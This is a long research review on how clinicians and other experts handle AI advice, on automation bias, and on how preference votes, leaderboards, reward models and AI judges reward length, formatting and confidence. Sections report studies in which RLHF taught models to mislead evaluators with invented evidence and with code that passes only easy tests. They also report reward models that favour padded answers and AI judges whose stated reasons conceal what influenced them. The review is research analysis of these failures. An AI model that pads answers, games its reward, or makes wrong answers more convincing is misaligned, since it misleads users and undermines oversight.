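Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describe another experiment in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate on their own, but not when they had AI advice. A hurried expert with AI advice may therefore make good decisions without checking much, in which case the decisions reflect the AI's accuracy more than the expert's knowledge.

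### Whether the checks separate right from wrong

An expert who rejects more advice than a novice may be better at telling right advice from wrong (a higher d′ in signal detection theory) or may just be harder to persuade (a higher c). Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, and their results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. Ten of the studies measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI. Experts agreed less often than non-experts in five of them, and the other five found no clear relationship. Only two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in particular.

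Reluctance to follow AI advice can lead to errors when the advice is right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), reports that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and ended up wrong in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

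*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) gives more detail on what happens when experts overrule an AI. Ear specialists and residents diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. The table covers the 499 cases in which their first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| | Cases of disagreement | Accepted the AI's diagnosis | Rejected it | Right after rejecting it |
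|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 50 (66%) | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| Senior residents | 187 | 157 (84%) | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 236 | 188 (80%) | 48 | 8 (17%) |

The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis at the highest rate, and 15 of their 26 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. The AI must have been wrong in the 11 cases they got right, so it was right in at most 15. Compared with accepting every diagnosis, the professors had a net loss of at most four correct diagnoses, and they may have had a net gain. The junior residents may have had a net loss of as many as 32, since the AI could have been right in up to 40 of their 48 rejections.

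So when professors rejected the AI's advice, they were right much more often than junior residents were. Senior residents did about as well as the professors, so the benefit of experience may level off. These numbers are small, and the AI's advice was a diagnosis without a chatbot's persuasive prose. Outside medicine, the study of programmers judging AI-written assertions found no evidence that experience improved their accuracy.

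Checks can't reliably separate right from wrong when experts disagree about what is right, and the physicians who looked for errors in the same medical answers did disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines this problem in HealthBench, a large set of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test AI models. Physicians judge whether the answers meet specific criteria. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained little of the disagreement.

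Missing information mattered more. When a case lacked details or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. For example, if physicians would otherwise disagree on 20% of answers, they would disagree on 39% in such cases. Medical uncertainty that more information would not resolve made no detectable difference. This is encouraging because people can supply missing details.

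Physicians also agreed more about very good and very bad answers than about those in between, though this is partly an artefact of how agreement was calculated. A convincing wrong answer is likely to fall in the middle, where a second expert's opinion is hardest to predict. The factors the researchers examined left most of the disagreement unexplained.

### Whether the AI's answer overrides the expert's judgement

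Experiments that give experts deliberately wrong advice come closest to testing this premise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a rating of how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

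| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who relied only on their own reading would do about equally well in both columns if the mammograms were equally difficult. Experience reduced the gap from 60 points to 37, so its protection was real but far from complete. The AI gave only a category, with no explanation, so fluency did not cause the gap. The experiment had no condition without AI, so each gap also includes the help radiologists got from correct ratings.

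*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and other resources, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT recommendations for three of the six cases.

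The physicians given error-free recommendations diagnosed 90.5% of cases correctly, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones. The second group's figure covers six cases, only three of which had errors in the recommendations. If that group did as well as the other on the three error-free cases, it was right only about 62% of the time on the rest. That would be almost 30 points lower, even though some physicians never read the flawed advice.

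This experiment also had no group working without AI, so some of the fall comes from losing good advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were on their own, so they must have given up some correct judgements.

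Even so, experts kept many of their correct judgements. By the estimate above, the physicians in Pakistan were right in about three-fifths of the cases where the advice was flawed. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings more than twice as often as the least experienced, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) likewise identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's.

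Experts can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a sound answer. Physicians rated GPT-3's answers lower when they knew the source, and if the reason was prejudice, it could cause this mistake too.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Experts who read the AI's answer before making their own decision may anchor on it, which means starting from its answer and adjusting too little. Deciding first gives them a judgement to compare with the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing half their participants the AI's advice before their first decision and the other half only afterwards.

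When the AI came first, the share of laypeople who were deferential was about eight percentage points higher, though chance could explain this once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Among physicians who read written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher. Because the researchers randomly assigned the order, differences in skill are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison with medical students. But each combination of order and advice had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is about four people. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders in both groups.

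*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. The AI was a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own reasoning with the physician's. Seventy US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, diagnosed written cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher.

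This is consistent with anchoring. The AI scored 87% by itself, so physicians who anchored on it were usually anchoring on correct advice. The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice, and seeing the AI's answer first should do the most harm when that answer is wrong. Even with this accurate AI, when physicians answered first and then read its analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in about 35%.

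Having the physician answer first had another drawback, because the AI received the physician's answer along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI seems to have anchored on the physician's diagnoses. If an AI has already read a physician's opinion, its agreement is weak evidence that the opinion is right. To get two independent opinions, a physician would have to write down a diagnosis before reading the AI's and not include it when asking the AI.

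## What preference votes reward and what models learn from them

A preference vote can affect people who never read the answers, because it can raise a model's public ranking and help train later models. Random mistakes matter little in a large set of votes, since those favoring one model roughly cancel out those favoring the other. But when most voters respond to the same surface cue, its effect does not cancel out, so if people generally prefer longer answers, collecting more votes only measures that preference more precisely.

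### How votes become a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a voting website now called Arena. A visitor asks two models the same question and votes for the better answer. The site names the models only after the vote. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

A model's share of wins depends partly on which opponents it faced. To allow for this, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each AI model a strength, β:

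probability that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B)

The logistic function σ turns the difference in strength between two models into the probability that one beats the other. If they are equally strong, the probability is 50%. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and voting sites rescale them to look like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning.

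In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists. With one such term, the formula becomes:

probability that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × difference in style)

The program can separate length from strength because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the program attributes part of A's success to length. The weight γ therefore estimates cue use. It does not measure cue validity, because the vote data doesn't show which answers were right.

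Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A's odds of winning are then 1.5 to 1, which puts it about 70 points ahead. If γ is 0.25, the extra length multiplies those odds by e^0.25, or about 1.28. Dividing 1.5 by 1.28 gives the odds for answers of equal length, about 1.17 to 1. A's lead shrinks to about 27 points, and the formula predicts that A would win 54% of the votes.

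When LMSYS held all four features constant, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

### How much length and formatting count

The most recent large analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers 137,293 French-language votes in which people chose a winner. The votes come from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. The table compares its results with two earlier analyses of Arena votes, one by LMSYS and one in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). Each figure is the increase in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of the feature. The Arena percentages are calculated from the published weights.

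| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena, 2025 | Compar:IA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 28% | 27% | 8% |
| Bold text | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Headings | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Lists | 3% | 2% | 2% (may be chance) |

The smaller figure for length in 2026 doesn't show that voters have stopped rewarding it. Arena measured the difference in length between two answers relative to their combined length, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference. Zilinskas and colleagues also included measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, which overlap with length. Before they added those measures, length had the largest weight of any feature.

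The features are also hard to separate, because long answers tend to contain more headings, lists and bold text. Bold text raised the odds by 27% when it was the only feature in the formula, by 19% alongside the other kinds of formatting, and by 11% with everything included. It mattered much less when people had continued the conversation before voting. Those people may have read more closely, but because they chose to continue, they may also differ from other voters in other ways.

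Holding all the features constant moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Holding only formatting constant dropped Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and raised GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a simpler comparison, based on votes by users of the company's own chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so longer answers may have won because better models wrote them. Slower answers also did better, perhaps because people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought.

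Tone matters too. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time on Arena, although tone had far less weight than length in LMArena's fitted formula.

Most votes are still hard to predict from style. The blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena votes from 11 features such as word count, bold text and hedging, without using what the answers meant. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, while random guessing would score 0.5.

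### How votes become a training signal

Companies can't ask people to judge every answer that a chatbot writes during training. Instead, they train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts people's votes. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that people prefer answer A = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

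A ranking gives each AI model one score, but a reward model scores every answer from its text. It can therefore use any feature that helps predict votes, including length. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that earn high rewards, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Voters only choose between two answers, but training can keep adding whatever raises the reward, so a mild preference among voters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot's answers.

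Early reward models often gave high scores to long answers, whether or not those answers were helpful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how chatbots learnt to pad their answers with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases. Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from the data they use to train reward models.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the result on five reward models. For each school mathematics problem in a set, the researchers had an AI write a wrong solution, a right one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a wordier right one of about 480 words. A good reward model should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the right one is short or long.

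The oldest of the five models, from 2023, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but usually preferred the right solution when it was the wordy one. It was evidently rewarding length. Several newer models were more likely to prefer a wrong solution if the right one was wordy, so the attempt to remove the bias toward length had apparently created a bias against it.

All five reward models also penalised doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were stated with doubt. This supports the suggestion by Steyvers and colleagues that training on preferences helps explain why chatbots sound surer than they should, though Fein and colleagues tested reward models, not the chatbots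 trained with them.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to each bias and removing it. This did not significantly lower the models' accuracy on a general test. The method worked less well on the tendency to reward agreement with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts training pressure to other biases, which would fit the newer models' bias against long answers.

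### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If reward models share voters' weaknesses, training could make a chatbot more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small open models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

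The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model based on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because programmers in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged answers written before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code.

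| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were right. In the first row, people ended up wrong 59% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than guessing. People did not put in less effort after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

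The trained models' wrong answers had fewer of the flaws people look for. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the invented quotations and statistics were more relevant and its arguments had fewer contradictions. The wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set.

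Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 conference paper. They found that during training the question-answering model received only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The programming model also received cut-off versions of about a third of its problems.

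They then repeated the training on general preferences with the full stories, a newer model and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model did not improve, but perhaps not why its accuracy fell as the reward rose.

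Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, so it remains unknown whether the corrected model's remaining errors would be more convincing than before. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

The reward model in the original experiment couldn't see the story. Public voters are often in a similar position, such as a novice who votes on an answer about kidney disease with nothing to check it against. The corrected experiment is more encouraging, because a reward model trained on general preferences did improve accuracy once it had the evidence. How well a human or AI judge does may depend largely on whether it can see what would prove an answer wrong.

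### Votes from the public and from specialists

Arena's separate Expert ranking uses the 5.5% of questions that most resemble an expert's in their specificity and the reasoning they require. In December 2025 data from LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored almost the same on general questions, at 1460 and 1465 points, but Opus led by 105 points on expert questions. Both rankings held style constant.

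This may mean that experts notice differences that other voters miss. But the two groups also asked different questions, so Opus may have been better at hard questions. The site also identifies experts by what they ask, without checking their qualifications.

A fairer comparison has both groups judge the same answers, as some of the medical studies did. If the ratings collected by Afolabi and colleagues had been votes, the physicians would probably have ranked GPT-5 first, while the laypeople would have come close to a three-way tie. However, the two groups rated different qualities.

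General education doesn't appear to remove the preference for length. In Scale AI's study, 89% of the users had a college degree and more than half had an advanced or professional one. Specialists sometimes prefer the shorter answer when judging questions in their own field. The evaluators at the German drug information centre almost always did, though they could tell which answers were the chatbot's.

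### Paying experts and writing criteria

Paid experts would run more domain checks before voting than public voters do, but they still skip some checks and disagree with one another. In the study by Wen and colleagues, programmers could earn up to $9 for a correct judgement but still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a stricter method for judging AI-written research reports. Experts write questions on topics they know very well, often from their own research, and rate the reports on separate criteria instead of giving one overall preference. Because the experts write the questions themselves, they are likely to have the relevant knowledge, though they may not use it.

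Written criteria help most when they direct people to something they would otherwise skip, as the questions about citations did for the scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues. A criterion such as "the answer is thorough" is less useful, because a judge can tick it after glancing at the headings. People still disagree when they apply specific criteria, as the physicians in HealthBench did.

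Where a computer can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues did this in an additional experiment, and their models were right more often and misled people far less when they were wrong. The check has to be demanding, though. Their main programming experiment used only the two easiest automatic tests, and the model learnt to pass easy tests. Most advice on health or law can't be checked automatically.

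### AI judges

AI judges are language models that choose the better of two answers. They cost less than experts and don't get tired, but they also respond to surface cues. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six such judges 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached made-up labels, such as dates of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts and measured how much more often a judge chose the first text when it had the favourable label.

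GPT-4o chose the first Reddit answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the 2025 label, but it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. The largest effect was on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which chose creative texts 74 points more often when their authors were labeled as educated but mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons. Averaged over all the labels and judges, the effect was about 18 points for the Reddit answers and 23 for the creative texts. Labels for the author's gender had little effect, and labels for ethnicity had small, inconsistent effects.

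Some judges mentioned the labels, but this did not make them fairer. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons for the Reddit answers and still shifted by 32 points. An AI judge's reasons are therefore a poor guide to what influenced it.

The labels were irrelevant only because the researchers had made them up. A science answer that really dated from 1950 might well be out of date, so preferring the newer one is not absurd. The judges were also older models, and two of the six, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave fairly stable judgments.

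The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. *Ideation Arena* (2026), a study of AI-written research ideas, had 11 AI judges compare the same pairs of ideas in both orders. Ten of them gave the same overall verdict between 71% and 93% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time. Developers can catch this problem by running each comparison in both orders and discarding verdicts that change. This doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change their length.

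Adding more AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same preferences. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, the majority verdict of eight AI judges matched people's preferences less well than one small model trained on such preferences did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a comparison of 42 AI judges with human ratings, also warns against treating agreement among AI judges as agreement with people. But agreement with people is a limited goal if the concern is how people vote, because an AI judge that predicts public votes perfectly will also reproduce the public's preference for bold text.

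### Style as part of quality

A preference for well-presented answers can be reasonable. Headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer, and bold text can make a warning harder to miss. A longer answer may also be more complete, so controlling for length can remove some of the credit a model deserves.

Suppose two models recommend the same medicine, but one uses 150 more words. If the extra words describe the side effects, voters are right to prefer the longer answer, and the adjusted ranking wrongly takes away some of the credit. If they only repeat the recommendation, the adjustment is fair. The formula includes only the number of words, so it treats both cases alike.

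Style can be hard to separate from content, as the results for vocabulary variety show. In the French votes, answers with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 17% higher odds of winning. This result and the one for bold text were the most stable in the study. The researchers measured variety within short stretches of text, so it hardly depended on length. Varied wording can be mere polish, but answers that repeat a point also tend to repeat words, so voters who prefer variety may partly be rejecting padding.

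Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with outside tests of the models' abilities, but did not find that the adjusted rankings measured ability better than the raw ones. They recommend publishing both so that readers can see which models' positions depend on presentation. In August 2025, Arena announced that it would show unadjusted scores by default for AI search engines, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

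Arena has continued to correct for influences that are harder to defend as signs of quality. In May 2026, it added terms for two biases in votes cast during ordinary conversations. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In June, it started a ranking of AI agents that also uses people's behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent produces. Someone who downloads a file found it worth keeping, but they may also have judged it by its appearance.

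A randomised experiment could separate style from content better than any adjustment to existing votes. Researchers could take one answer, add padding to some copies and useful details to others, and see which copies voters prefer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.
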